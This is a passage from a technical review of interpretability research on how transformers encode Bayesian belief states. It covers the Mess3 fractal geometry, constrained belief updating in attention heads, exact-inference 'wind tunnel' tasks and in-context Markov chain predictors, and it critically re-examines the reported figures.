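In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for this geometry inside a transformer they had trained only to predict the next Mess3 token. They fed it every possible input and recorded the 64 numbers in its residual stream after the last layer. They fitted a linear probe, b ≈ Wa + c, from each activation vector a to the optimal belief b for the same input. This gave a plane in the 64-dimensional space, and the activations projected onto it formed the predicted fractal.

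A probe with 64 inputs might force unrelated data into the right shape, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. The pattern appeared gradually during training. A probe fitted on 20% of the transformer's inputs placed the other 80% about as accurately as one fitted on all of them. When the researchers shuffled which belief was paired with each input, leaving the target fractal unchanged, the probe mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle.

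Mess3 is still a lenient test, because its optimal forecast already reveals the belief. If ηₖ is the probability of the state that matches token k, then

P(next token = k) = β + (α − β)[x + (1 − 3x)ηₖ].

Unless α or x equals 1/3, anyone who knows the forecast can solve this equation for ηₖ. A network that forecasts accurately must therefore encode the belief in some form in its last layer.

The same study used a second process that avoids this problem. *Random–Random–XOR*, or RRXOR, emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. It has five hidden states, and an observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about which state it is in. Many of these beliefs give the same forecast for the next bit, so a network trained only to predict that bit could have merged them. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between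 beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between forecasts (R² = 0.31).

The RRXOR geometry, however, was absent from the last layer and appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all the layers into one long vector. They explain that the network can discard, before its output, distinctions that do not affect the next token.

For Mess3, the last layer nearly matches the Bayesian answer, and small transformers trained on some other filtering tasks come at least as close. The probe does not show how the network arrives at the right belief without a recursive update.

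### A second fractal between attention and output

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) looked at an earlier point in the computation. They trained single-layer transformers, one for each pair of x and α. The layer consisted of attention followed by a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately. They recorded the residual stream between attention and the MLP, and again after the MLP, for every sequence of up to ten tokens.

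They used *principal component analysis* instead of fitting a probe. This method finds the directions in which activations vary most and needs no information about beliefs. In some cases they rotated these directions slightly to align them with the theory. Between attention and the MLP, the activations formed a fractal with a clearly different shape from the optimal one. After the MLP, they formed the optimal fractal. The gap in this case is therefore a difference in internal geometry partway through a computation whose final result is close to optimal.

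The explanation starts from what an attention head can compute. At position t, a head adds to the residual stream the vector

cₜ = Σ Aₜₛ vₛ, summed over positions s up to t.

The attention weights Aₜₛ are nonnegative and sum to one for each t. In the first layer, the vector vₛ depends only on the token at position s and on the position itself. In the Bayesian update, a token's effect also depends on the observer's belief when the token arrived, and a first-layer head has no access to that belief when it computes vₛ.

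Piotrowski and colleagues therefore wrote down a rule that uses each token separately:

P(Sₜ) + Σ [P(Sₜ | Zₛ = zₛ) − P(Sₜ)], summed over positions s up to t.

Here Sₜ is the current hidden state and Zₛ is the token at position s. The rule starts from the belief without any context, 1/3 for each state, and adds one correction per token. It computes each correction as though the observer had seen only that token. The paper calls this rule *constrained belief updating*, and it serves as the constrained reference.

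The rule also determines how fast old tokens should lose influence. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, a 0 shifts the probabilities of the three states by +0.267, −0.133 and −0.133, which add up to zero. One step later, each state keeps 1 − 2x of its own shift and receives x times the sum of the other two shifts. That sum is minus its own shift, so its new shift is (1 − 2x) − x = 1 − 3x times the original. After n steps, the factor is (1 − 3x)ⁿ.

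For x = 0.15, a token's contribution is multiplied by 0.55 at each step. A 0 token adds 0.267 to the probability of state 1 when it is the latest token, 0.147 one step later and 0.081 after two steps. Because the head uses the same vₛ for every later position, this decay must come from the attention weights. This is the same kind of sum as the leaky running sum that nearly solves the mouse task, but a transformer can compute it at every position in parallel.

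### What the additive rule gets wrong

For a run of 0s with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the full and constrained updates give these probabilities for state 1:

| Tokens seen | Full Bayesian update | Constrained update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0, 0 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| Endless run of 0s | 0.818 | 0.926 |

In the full update, each further 0 raises the probability carried over from the previous step by a smaller amount. The second 0 raises it by 0.255, the third by 0.234, and one late in a long run by 0.218. The constrained update adds 0.267 every time, so it overcounts repeated evidence.

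The constrained update overcounts only for some values of α. When α = 0.4, each token is weaker evidence, and an endless run of 0s takes the constrained update to 0.481, slightly below the full update's 0.492. The excess grows as tokens become more reliable. At x = 0.15, once α exceeds about 0.63, a long enough run of 0s pushes the constrained sum above 1, so it is no longer a probability.

The arithmetic also explains why the two fractals look different. In the constrained update, each new token multiplies the distance from the triangle's centre by 0.55 and adds a fixed shift. For long sequences, the pattern therefore consists of three copies of itself, each 55% of the full size. The full update shrinks some parts of the triangle more than others, which distorts the copies.

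A researcher who saw only the network's forecasts could easily have missed all this. After an endless run of 0s, a network that forecast the next token directly from the constrained belief would give another 0 a probability of 0.464, where the reference gives 0.44. The KL divergence between these forecasts is about 0.001 nats, compared with about 0.025 nats for a forecaster that ignored the context.

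These figures use the conditional probabilities in the rule above. The February 2025 version of the paper also writes the rule with a transition matrix rescaled so that each row adds up to one. It treats the two forms as equivalent, but they differ for Mess3 because the rescaled matrix leaves out the evidence that a token gives about the state before it. With the rescaled matrix, a single 0 raises the probability of state 1 by only 0.189, to 0.522 instead of the correct 0.6. After two 0s, the probability is 0.626 instead of 0.735.

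The mismatch matters for any claim that the network overcounts evidence, but it barely affects the tests. Because Mess3 is symmetric across its three states, the two forms differ only by an overall factor of about 0.71. Both have the same correction directions, rate of decay and fractal shape.

### Testing the predictions in trained networks

The attention pattern provided the most direct test. In a network trained with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the attention weights hardly depended on which tokens were present. They fell with distance at approximately the predicted rate, a factor of 0.55 per token.

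That rate is informative because the constrained update is not the most accurate additive rule. Neighbouring tokens partly repeat the same information, so a rule fitted to minimise squared error would discount old tokens faster, by a factor of about 0.47 per token. After an endless run of 0s, that rule would give state 1 a probability of about 0.807, much closer to the Bayesian 0.818 than the constrained update gets. The head's reported decay nevertheless fits the constrained update's separate corrections. This may be because the MLP can still correct the result, so attention does not have to produce the final belief.

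Piotrowski and colleagues also derived the directions and lengths that the vectors vₛ should have. All the vectors for a given token should be parallel, whatever its position, and in the trained network they formed three clusters at the corners of a triangle. Their lengths should be inversely proportional to the attention that a token receives from the next position, because a large weight on a short vector has the same effect as a small weight on a long one. In the trained network, the first token received much more attention from its successor than later tokens did from theirs, and its vector was correspondingly shorter.

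A third prediction was that the *embeddings*, the vectors that enter the layer before attention acts, would lie parallel to the vₛ vectors. The observed embeddings did, in clusters near the centre of the triangle. They can be this small because attention can produce nearly all of the constrained update in a long context. Attention weights of 0.45, 0.248, 0.136 and so on, each 0.55 times the one before, add up to one. If every vₛ is 1/0.45, or about 2.2, times the correction for a single token, the weighted sum equals the constrained update and the embeddings don't need to add anything.

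The embeddings at the first two positions lay along the line the theory predicted but pointed the opposite way, and Piotrowski and colleagues did not know why.

The prediction about the number of heads came from the sign of 1 − 3x, an eigenvalue of the process's transition matrix. It is negative when x is greater than 1/3. With x = 0.5, for example, the process never stays in the same state from one step to the next. A token that suggests the process is in state 1 now is therefore evidence against state 1 one step later and weak evidence for it two steps later. The correction has to alternate in sign as the token gets further back: +0.267, −0.133, +0.067 and so on for α = 0.6. A single head cannot do this, because its attention weights are never negative and vₛ does not change with distance.

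Two heads can produce an effect that alternates with distance. In the simplest arrangement, one head covers the even distances and the other covers the odd distances, with their vₛ vectors pointing in opposite directions. Transformers with one head forecast worse when x was above 1/3, and at x = 0.5 they did not form the correct geometry. Adding a second head produced the correct geometry. The two heads' vectors pointed in opposite directions, and their combined effect alternated as predicted. A single layer with two heads was enough for a low KL divergence from the optimal forecasts at every setting tested.

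Changing the number of heads is the closest the study comes to an intervention, and it shows that the constraint on attention has the predicted effect on what a network can learn. The other tests compare weights and activations with formulas. Patching one head's output in a trained network and checking whether the final belief moves by the predicted amount would test more directly whether the network uses this algorithm.

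### From the constrained belief to the Bayesian one

The constrained update matched the geometry after attention well for α between 0.2 and 0.6. Outside that range the fit gradually worsened, although the overall structure stayed similar. The range includes α = 1/3, where tokens carry no information, so the update fits best where each token is weak evidence and interactions between tokens matter least. Piotrowski and colleagues left the deviations to future work.

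The MLP has to turn the constrained belief into the Bayesian one at each position, without information from any other position. This is possible in principle because, at x = 0.15, no two sequences of the same length give exactly the same sum. The learned function stretches some regions of the fractal and compresses others to align it with the optimal one. The study explains the attention mechanism in detail but mostly describes what the MLP does, without working out how its weights do it.

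The activations also encode information other than the belief. For x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the first two principal components account for 88.9% of the variance after attention but 76.8% at the final position. With α = 0.2 and the same x, a single component accounts for 96.2% of the variance at the final position. A belief triangle that was symmetric in the three states would have equal variance in two directions, so this component probably encodes mostly something other than the belief.

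### Whether the theory or the algorithm came first

Accounts of this work differ on whether the constrained reference led to the algorithm. In a progress report, Simplex (2025), the research organisation where Riechers and Shai work, says the theory came first. By its account, the researchers restricted the recursive equations to what attention can compute, derived the constrained geometry and then found it in the activations.

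The paper suggests a different order. Its author contributions statement credits Piotrowski with having "discovered the attention-based constrained belief updating algorithm" and says Riechers developed the mathematical theory with Piotrowski and Shai. In the derivation, the observation that attention decays as (1 − 3x)ⁿ comes before the assumption that attention performs the constrained update. An earlier workshop abstract by Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, likewise describes finding the process that forms the fractals and connecting it to the updating equations.

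The researchers most likely found the algorithm by analyzing the attention heads, then used the constrained reference to explain it and to obtain exact relations to check. The optimal reference was still important to the discovery. It led the researchers to expect a triangle of beliefs, which gave them coordinates for the vectors inside the head, and it made the fractal after attention stand out as something to explain. Without those coordinates, they would have seen three clusters of vectors and a decaying attention pattern with no obvious connection between them.

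### Other processes and larger models

In the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Piotrowski and colleagues extended the analysis to transformers with several layers, where later layers refine the beliefs built by the first. RRXOR is a harder case for the theory because no single token is informative by itself. Seeing a 0 makes it more likely that the process has just emitted a 0 as the first of its two random bits, and less likely that it has just emitted a 1 as that bit. One step later, both possibilities lead to the same states with the same probabilities, so the correction vanishes.

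Under the constrained update, tokens before the latest therefore contribute nothing, and the forecast is always 50:50. Yet an observer who has worked out where the groups of three begin can predict every third bit with certainty. The transformer that Shai and colleagues trained represented the 36 beliefs of RRXOR, so it must have combined tokens before forming those beliefs. A constrained reference for such a network would have to describe several layers at once, and no single layer could be compared with the optimum, because the RRXOR geometry appears only across layers.

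A transformer's beliefs about more complicated processes can still be readable after its last layer. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a transformer predicted the joint output of two processes that influence each other, one of them from the Mess3 family. A linear probe after the last layer recovered the belief about each process with an R² of at least 0.992, and swapping the order of the processes gave a similar result. This extends a result from the same year by Shai and others on processes that do not interact.

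Simplex has applied the same theory to in-context learning. When the training data come from several separate sources, an observer has to infer both which source is active and what state it is in. The progress report gives the example of 29 coins with biases evenly spaced from 1/30 to 29/30. Suppose the current coin is fair. Before any flips, the optimal forecast for heads is 0.5, and the expected loss is 0.693 nats. After one head, coins biased towards heads become more probable, so the forecast rises to 0.656 and the expected loss to 0.744 nats. The loss falls again only as further flips show that the coin is fair. Training on more coins makes the rise larger and the recovery slower, and the experiments showed the same pattern.

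Another Simplex project suggests that a classical hidden Markov model is not always the right basis for the reference. Some processes need infinitely many hidden states to generate under ordinary probability, but only a few under quantum theory or a still more general mathematical scheme. Networks trained on such processes represented beliefs over the small set of generalised states rather than the classical ones, so a probe built on the classical model would have had the wrong target.

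Two studies from 2026 examine this question in language models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* tests models whose only exposure to the hidden Markov process is in their prompt. Because a prompt has a limited length, its target is the part of the geometry that finite sequences can reach.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) replaced bare tokens with ordinary-looking text that depended on a hidden variable with eight states. A linear probe on the trained model's residual stream recovered a noisier version of the optimal observer's belief. Part of that success can be explained without Bayesian updating, because the optimal belief is nearly certain after enough text from one state, so a model that only recognises the current state will also score well. A control model that had seen the eight states equally often came within about 0.08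 of the trained model's R². The study attributes only this difference to the trained model's knowledge of how one state constrains the next.

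## Elimination and filtering tasks where networks match Bayes almost exactly

Each Mess3 transformer learned a single process, so training could store that process's parameters in the weights. A harder test gives the network a new problem in every sequence. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Aggarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) introduces two such tests with known exact answers, called *Bayesian wind tunnels*. Small transformers matched these answers almost perfectly on sequences of the training length.

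### The two tasks and their exact answers

In the elimination task, a computer draws a random *bijection*, a one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols onto themselves. The network sees input–output pairs one at a time and predicts each output before it appears. No input occurs twice and no two inputs share an output, so after k pairs the optimal prediction rules out the k outputs that have already appeared and gives each of the others probability 1/(20 − k).

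Aggarwal and colleagues measure a forecast's uncertainty by its *entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. The optimal forecast has an entropy of log₂(20 − k), which falls from 4.32 bits before any pairs to 1 bit when two outputs remain.

In the filtering task, the network tracks the state of a hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols. Each sequence has its own transition matrix (the probabilities of moving between states) and emission matrix (the probabilities of each symbol in each state), with each row drawn uniformly from all possible probability distributions. A ten-token header encodes the matrices, and 20 observations follow. After each observation, the network outputs a probability for each possible current state. The reference is the *forward algorithm*, which uses the same kind of recursive update as the reference for Mess3. These networks were trained to predict the hidden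 state itself, whereas the Mess3 transformers were trained only to predict the next token.

A network can't memorize the answers to either task because there are too many possible problems. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, bijections, of which about 100,000 were used in training, according to the paper. Even with coarse rounding, there are more than 10⁴⁰ possible hidden Markov models. A network could still use an approximate rule that works on most problems like those in training.

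### Errors for four architectures

The error is the absolute difference between the network's entropy and the exact entropy, averaged over positions. A six-layer transformer had an error of 0.003 bits on 2,000 new bijections. A nine-layer transformer had an error of 0.000075 bits on the filtering task, and five training runs gave nearly identical results. Both networks had about 2.7 million parameters.

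A later version of the paper compares more architectures, including *Mamba*, and adds a third task, *associative recall*, in which the network retrieves the item paired with a given cue. Mamba keeps a running state, as a recurrent network does, but the current input determines how that state changes.

| Architecture | Elimination | Filtering, 20 observations | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|---|
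| Transformer | 0.003 bits | 0.000075 bits; 0.049 in the later comparison | 100% |
| Mamba | Succeeds | 0.024 bits | 97.8% |
| LSTM | Succeeds | Fails | 0.5% (chance) |
| MLP | 1.85 bits | 0.41 bits | Fails |

The two filtering errors for the transformer differ by a factor of about 650. Mamba's error is lower than the larger one but about 320 times the smaller one, so the paper's claim that Mamba is better at filtering depends on which transformer run it is compared with.

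Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to three abilities: accumulating evidence, carrying a belief through changes of state, and retrieving items by content. On their account, transformers have all three, Mamba has the first two, LSTMs have only the first, and MLPs have none. In the LSTM's final layer, a single direction accounted for 92.3% of the variance, and a linear probe could barely predict the exact entropy (R² = 0.004). Mamba's activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state, and a linear probe predicted the entropy better (R² = 0.40).

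Other recurrent networks have updated their beliefs as the state changed. The network trained on the mouse task did so when the blocks switched, and Genewein and colleagues' network did so when the coin's bias changed. Each of those networks learned one fixed process, but the LSTM in the filtering task had to read a new process from the header every time. It may have failed at reading the process rather than at updating its beliefs.

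The MLP's failure is weak evidence that the tasks require attention. The MLP had at least 18 layers, each at least 384 units wide, so the connections between layers used nearly all of its 2.7 million parameters. Reading a whole sequence at once would have taken millions more parameters, so the MLP probably processed each position separately, without the memory that both tasks require. The first version of the paper concluded that attention was necessary, but Mamba performs the filtering task well without it.

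Equal entropies also don't guarantee equal beliefs, although the paper treats matching entropy as a sufficient test of correct inference. If the exact belief is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0) and a network outputs (0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0, 0), both have an entropy of 1.16 bits, even though the KL divergence between them is 1.68 bits. The entropy error alone could not detect this mistake, but training on the log loss makes it unlikely because the loss would be high.

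Aswadi and colleagues propose a test that covers more than single forecasts. They let a transformer continue a sequence by feeding it samples from its own forecasts, then calculate the hidden quantity from each completed sequence. After 5 ones and 27 zeros, the estimates from a transformer trained on coin flips had a distribution close to the exact posterior. The same test on the elimination task would check whether the completed mappings are uniformly distributed over the mappings that fit the pairs seen so far.

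### A three-stage account of the mechanism

The network's outputs were so close to the Bayesian answers that Aggarwal and colleagues could learn little about its mechanism from the differences, so they looked inside the network. They describe three stages, based mostly on evidence from the elimination task.

In the first stage, the first attention layer gives each input symbol its own direction, and the later steps use these directions as a frame. The key vectors for different symbols were nearly orthogonal, and removing one head in this layer hurt performance far more than removing any other head. In the second stage, the middle layers rule out possible outputs. Queries matched many keys in the first layer but only a few in the last, and removing any single layer raised the error more than tenfold.

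The third stage refines the forecast. Aggarwal and colleagues compared checkpoints after 100,000 and 150,000 training steps. Attention patterns barely changed between them, but the attention outputs for low-entropy forecasts spread from a tight cluster into a smooth curve ordered by entropy. Over the same period, the forecasts improved mostly at late positions, where few outputs remain. Linear probes for entropy changed most across the MLP layers, so the researchers concluded that attention moves information while the MLPs do most of the calculation.

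Only the removals are causal evidence, and they don't show what each component contributes. Training fits each layer to the outputs of earlier layers, so removing almost any layer could seriously harm the network's performance.

The geometric evidence is correlational and needs a baseline. With 192 dimensions divided among six heads, each key has 32 entries. Two random 32-dimensional vectors typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.18 in absolute value, so the keys might be nearly orthogonal even in an untrained network. The researchers fitted each probe to the activations before a layer and applied it to those after, so a change in the probe's error could mean that the layer had only moved the information to another direction.

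The exact answer also shows that elimination doesn't require three stages, because the optimal forecast depends only on which outputs have appeared. Suppose one attention head attends equally to all earlier outputs, regardless of which inputs they were paired with, and each output's value vector lowers the score of its own symbol by 300. After 18 pairs, the score of each symbol that has appeared is lowered by 300/18, or about 16.7, which makes that symbol roughly 17 million times less likely than one that hasn't appeared.

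The trained network may still work in stages, particularly if some inputs repeated. The task definition excludes repeats, but the paper describes individual runs in which entropy falls to nearly zero when an input reappears. A patching experiment could test the proposed mechanism more directly. Inserting the representation of one extra output should remove that symbol from the forecast and raise the probabilities of the others in equal proportion.

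Exact answers alone do not generally reveal which algorithm a network uses. However, Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, claims to prove that if a transformer with sigmoid activations gives exact posteriors for all inputs, its weights must implement belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities between connected variables. This result would not cover a network with small errors, and it does not extend across architectures. Mamba and the transformer both come close to the exact answer on the filtering task, although they process the sequence differently.

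### Running the network past its training length

Aggarwal and colleagues also ran the filtering transformer on sequences of 30 and 50 observations. They report that the error grew smoothly, with no jump at position 20, and call this strong evidence of a "position-independent recursive algorithm". The average errors suggest a less gradual change.

A transformer that filters can't use later observations, so its first 20 answers should be equally accurate in all three tests. We can therefore work out the average error at the added positions.

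| Observations | Average error over the run | Positions added | Implied average error there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000075 bits | 1–20 | 0.000075 bits |
| 30 | 0.0125 bits | 21–30 | 0.037 bits |
| 50 | 0.0288 bits | 31–50 | 0.053 bits |

The error is about 500 times higher over the ten positions after the training length than over the first 20. It could rise that much without a sudden step, but the curve has to bend sharply near position 20. A network that applied the same slightly imperfect update at every observation would not normally produce such a bend. Its old errors would fade as the hidden state changed and new observations arrived, so its total error would level off and be about the same at position 40 as at position 15.

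The bend doesn't rule out a recursive rule either. The network adds a separately learned vector for each position, and the vectors for positions past the training length were never trained, so they could have disrupted an otherwise sound computation.

A stronger objection is that the network has too few layers to perform the forward algorithm's updates one after another. In a transformer, the result of one layer can reach a later position only through the next layer, so nine layers allow at most nine dependent steps. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) discusses this limit on state tracking. The forward algorithm needs 20 successive updates even at the training length.

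One non-recursive alternative is to use only recent observations. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, a belief built from a limited window approaches the full belief as the window grows. For random matrices like those in the filtering task, the influence of the starting state typically falls to roughly 0.4 times its previous value at each step. After ten steps it is about 0.0001 of its original size, so ignoring older observations would change the belief very little in a typical model. A window rule would also work equally well at any position.

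A network could also combine observations in groups. Each observation corresponds to a matrix that updates the belief, and the matrices can be multiplied in any grouping as long as their order stays the same. One layer could combine neighbouring pairs, the next could combine pairs of pairs, and six layers would cover 64 observations. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) describes this and other shallow replacements for step-by-step updating. For hidden Markov models, *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (2024) proves that L layers can handle sequences of at least 2ᴸ observations. In its experiments, the depth needed was constant for random hidden Markov models but grew with the logarithm of the sequence length for more structured ones.

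A fixed-depth transformer could therefore produce the same curve without recursion. Researchers could test the explanations by training networks on hidden Markov models that forget slowly. If the starting state's influence is multiplied by 0.95 at each step instead of 0.4, about 0.6 of it remains after ten steps. A short window would then give large errors, but recursion or grouping would not. Testing far beyond 2⁹ = 512 observations would distinguish recursion from grouping, provided that training had covered the position vectors for those longer sequences or the network used relative positions.

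Patching offers a more direct test. A researcher could take two sequences with the same matrices and the same observation at position 15 but different histories, then swap their activations at that position. The network's next answers should follow the swapped belief if it updates its belief recursively, but those answers should hardly change if it reads a window of recent tokens directly.

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) tested networks on a related task that requires them to retain old information. They had to track the order of five objects through a series of swaps, where one missed swap can make the final order wrong. At eight times the training length, an ordinary eight-layer transformer found the final order less than 1% of the time, which is about chance for 120 possible orders. A version that passed its final state on to the next token was right 97% of the time. The result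 shows how badly an ordinary transformer can extrapolate when old inputs continue to matter, though it doesn't establish what the filtering network was doing.

For a different comparison, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a second network without attention in its top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at sequence length 20, 0.555 bits at length 30 and 1.79 bits at length 50. They concluded that late attention keeps the belief stable over long sequences. But the second network may have learned a different algorithm, so its failure is weak evidence of what late attention does in the first.

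Its errors also make it unclear which positions the averages include. The calculation used for the table gives an error of 3.64 bits at positions 31–50, but the entropies of two beliefs over five states can differ by at most 2.32 bits. Either the network's output covered more than the five states, or the averages left out some positions. If the averages covered only the added positions, the main network's error would still rise more than 160-fold after position 20.

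### A gap produced by relabelling

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated the experiments. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) accepts the results without repeating the experiments.

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), a follow-up involving two of the original researchers, had transformers infer what kind of rule had generated a mapping. In one task, half the mappings of 16 symbols were arbitrary and half were rotations, which add the same number to every input and wrap around after 15. After two input-output pairs that fit the same rotation, the odds that the mapping is a rotation are 15 to 1, and after three they are 210 to 1.

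With the numbers 0 to 15 as tokens, the average entropy error was 0.12 bits. When every sequence used new labels and gave their order in a header, the error was 1.28 bits. The exact answer is the same in both versions apart from the labels, so the reference is no harder to compute in the second. When the labels were arbitrary but stayed the same across sequences, the error was 0.009 bits, which shows that changing the labels caused the larger error.

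Dalal and colleagues then tested the steps separately. A network trained only to decode the header was 100% accurate, but one that also had to do the modular arithmetic was right 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Increasing the network from 2.8 million to 316 million parameters did not remove the failure on relabelled arithmetic tasks. Relabelling did not cause this failure when the task was to recognise mappings that undo themselves when applied twice, which requires no arithmetic. The researchers thus traced the gap to the step of combining the header with arithmetic, but they did not identify the circuit responsible.

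## Transformers inferring a Markov chain from context

The filtering network received each sequence's transition probabilities in a header. In a related experiment, a transformer has to infer them from the sequence itself. Its training sequences all come from a fixed set of processes, which may be small enough to memorize. The trained network may recognize only processes from that set, or it may also handle new ones. These outcomes require different reference models, so researchers compare the network with several.

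### Four predictors for one task

A *Markov chain* moves among its states as the hidden part of Mess3 does, but the observer sees the states directly. The chains here have ten states, so each has a 10 × 10 table of transition probabilities, with one row per current state. Before training, researchers draw K fixed tables, sampling each row uniformly from all possible distributions over the next state. Each training sequence comes from one of these K chains, chosen at random, and the network predicts each state from the ones before it. Researchers test generalization on sequences from newly drawn chains.

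The ideal forecast is again the posterior predictive distribution. Here it averages Tᵢⱼ, a chain's probability of moving from the current state i to state j, over the possible chains, so it depends on the prior. The prior of a *memorizing predictor* covers only the K training chains, while the prior of a *generalizing predictor* is the full distribution they were drawn from. Either kind can use the transitions in the sequence or only the frequencies of individual states, which gives four predictors. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) compared networks against all four.

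| Predictor | Chains in the prior | Evidence from the sequence | Forecast for state j |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | All possible chains | Single-state frequencies | (nⱼ + 1)/(n + 10) |
| 2-Gen | All possible chains | Transitions | (mᵢⱼ + 1)/(dᵢ + 10) |
| 1-Mem | K training chains | Single-state frequencies | Weighted average of the chains' Tᵢⱼ |
| 2-Mem | K training chains | Transitions | Weighted average of the chains' Tᵢⱼ |

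Here n is the length of the sequence so far, and nⱼ is the number of times j has appeared. dᵢ is the number of transitions so far from the current state i, and mᵢⱼ is the number of those that led to j. The memorizing predictors weight each training chain by the probability it gives to the evidence. 1-Gen and 1-Mem are constrained references, since each is roughly the best a solver could do if it ignored the order of the states when inferring the chain.

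Suppose the sequence so far is 3, 7, 3, 7, 3, 1, 3. State 3 has appeared four times, state 7 twice and state 1 once. 1-Gen assigns the highest probability to state 3, at 5/17 (0.29), although 3 has never followed 3. It assigns 3/17 (0.18) to state 7, 2/17 (0.12) to state 1 and 1/17 (0.06) to each of the others. 2-Gen counts only the states that came after the earlier 3s, which were 7 twice and 1 once. It therefore assigns 3/13 (0.23) to state 7, 2/13 (0.15) to state 1 and 1/13 (0.08) to each of the other eight states, including 3.

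A memorizing predictor can become confident much sooner. Suppose there are only two training chains, and they differ only in what follows state 3. The first moves from 3 to 7 with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1, while both move from 3 to 1 with probability 0.1. Leaving aside the starting state, the two moves from 3 to 7 make the sequence 36 times as likely under the first chain as under the second, so 2-Mem gives state 7 a probability of about 0.59. But if the sequence came from a new chain that moves from 3 to 7 with probability 0.3, 2-Gen would approach 0.3 as the sequence grew. 2-Mem could only predict a weighted average of 0.6 and 0.1, and would usually settle on one of them.

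With 128 training chains, Gibson and colleagues found that 2-Mem came close to its best performance after about 100 states, while 2-Gen needed about 10,000 to become comparable. 2-Mem is the exact Bayesian answer for the training data at every K. A network that follows 2-Gen therefore differs from the reference that matches its training data, even though it does much better than 2-Mem on new chains.

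### Earlier studies of the same task

Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained transformers on sequences from Markov chains drawn from a prior distribution. The networks first gave every state the same probability, then learned to predict from the frequencies of single states, and later switched rapidly to using transitions. Edelman and colleagues called the attention circuit behind the final solution a *statistical induction head*, and found evidence that the simpler single-state solution may delay its formation. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that their study assumed unlimited data, so the networks had no small set of chains to memorize.

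A network trained on a fixed set of chains can memorize them. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on between 4 and 2,048 chains and described the four predictors under other names. They used two tests to tell the predictors apart. The first shuffles the states in the input, which preserves their frequencies but destroys the transitions, so only a network that relies on transitions should do much worse. The second gives the network a sequence from a new chain and checks whether its forecasts are closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains, as they should be if the network memorizes.

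Park and colleagues also found that a weighted average of the four predictors matched the network's forecasts almost perfectly. With 64 training chains, the weight shifted from 1-Gen to 2-Gen and then, after about 1,000 training steps, slowly to 2-Mem. The researchers fitted the weights only on sequences from training chains, yet these weights predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall during training. This is good evidence that the four predictors capture how the network behaves. It doesn't establish that the network contains four separate procedures, because a single procedure could produce outputs that match a weighted average. Park and colleagues also found some preliminary evidence inside the network, where they could reconstruct the training chains' transition tables from MLP units when the network was memorizing, but not when 2-Gen dominated.

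### Following the network through training

Gibson and colleagues looked for the circuits in a transformer with two layers, each with an attention head followed by an MLP, and a residual stream of 64 numbers. They trained it on sequences of up to 256 states, with K ranging from 8 to 1,024 in the main experiments. At checkpoints throughout training, they measured the KL divergence of the network's forecasts from each predictor's, averaged over positions, giving equal weight to training chains and new ones.

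Early in training, the network was closest to 1-Gen at almost every K. With few chains, it then moved to 1-Mem and gradually to 2-Mem. With many chains, it jumped from 1-Gen to 2-Gen. With an intermediate number, it made the same jump but later drifted to 2-Mem. Below K₁*, which Gibson and colleagues estimate at about 94, the network never reaches 2-Gen. Above K₂*, which they put at about 7,000, it should stay at 2-Gen indefinitely. Researchers have found a similar threshold in the number of training tasks for linear regression.

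The attention patterns changed along with the forecasts. Gibson and colleagues measured how much of the first layer's attention went to the previous state, and how much of the second layer's went to states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. They also used the entropy of each layer's attention weights to calculate the effective number of positions it attended to.

| Nearest predictor | First attention layer | Second attention layer |
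|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen or 1-Mem | Spread over the sequence | Does not distinguish the two |
| 2-Gen | Preceding state | States that followed earlier occurrences of the current state |
| 2-Mem | Preceding state | Spread over the sequence |

The divergences can also fail to separate 1-Gen from 1-Mem. At large K, the network appeared close to both, which Gibson and colleagues attribute to both predictors being close to a uniform forecast. A rough calculation supports this. Each state's long-run frequency is roughly an average of ten random probabilities, so in a typical chain most frequencies lie between 0.07 and 0.13. A forecast based on these frequencies differs from a uniform one by only about 0.04 nats, compared with an average of 0.37 nats for a forecast based on the true transition probabilities. 1-Mem becomes nearly uniform at large K because many training chains have similar state frequencies,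 and averaging over those chains largely cancels out the differences in their transition probabilities. A small divergence from both predictors is therefore weak evidence for either one.

### Tracing circuits by ablating edges

Each component's input from the residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs. Gibson and colleagues treated each term in these sums as an edge in a graph, and had 23 edges after separating the queries, keys and values. They ran the network on 512 sequences and recorded the vector that passed along each edge. Then they replaced one edge's vectors at a time with their average over the batch and measured how much the network's forecasts changed.

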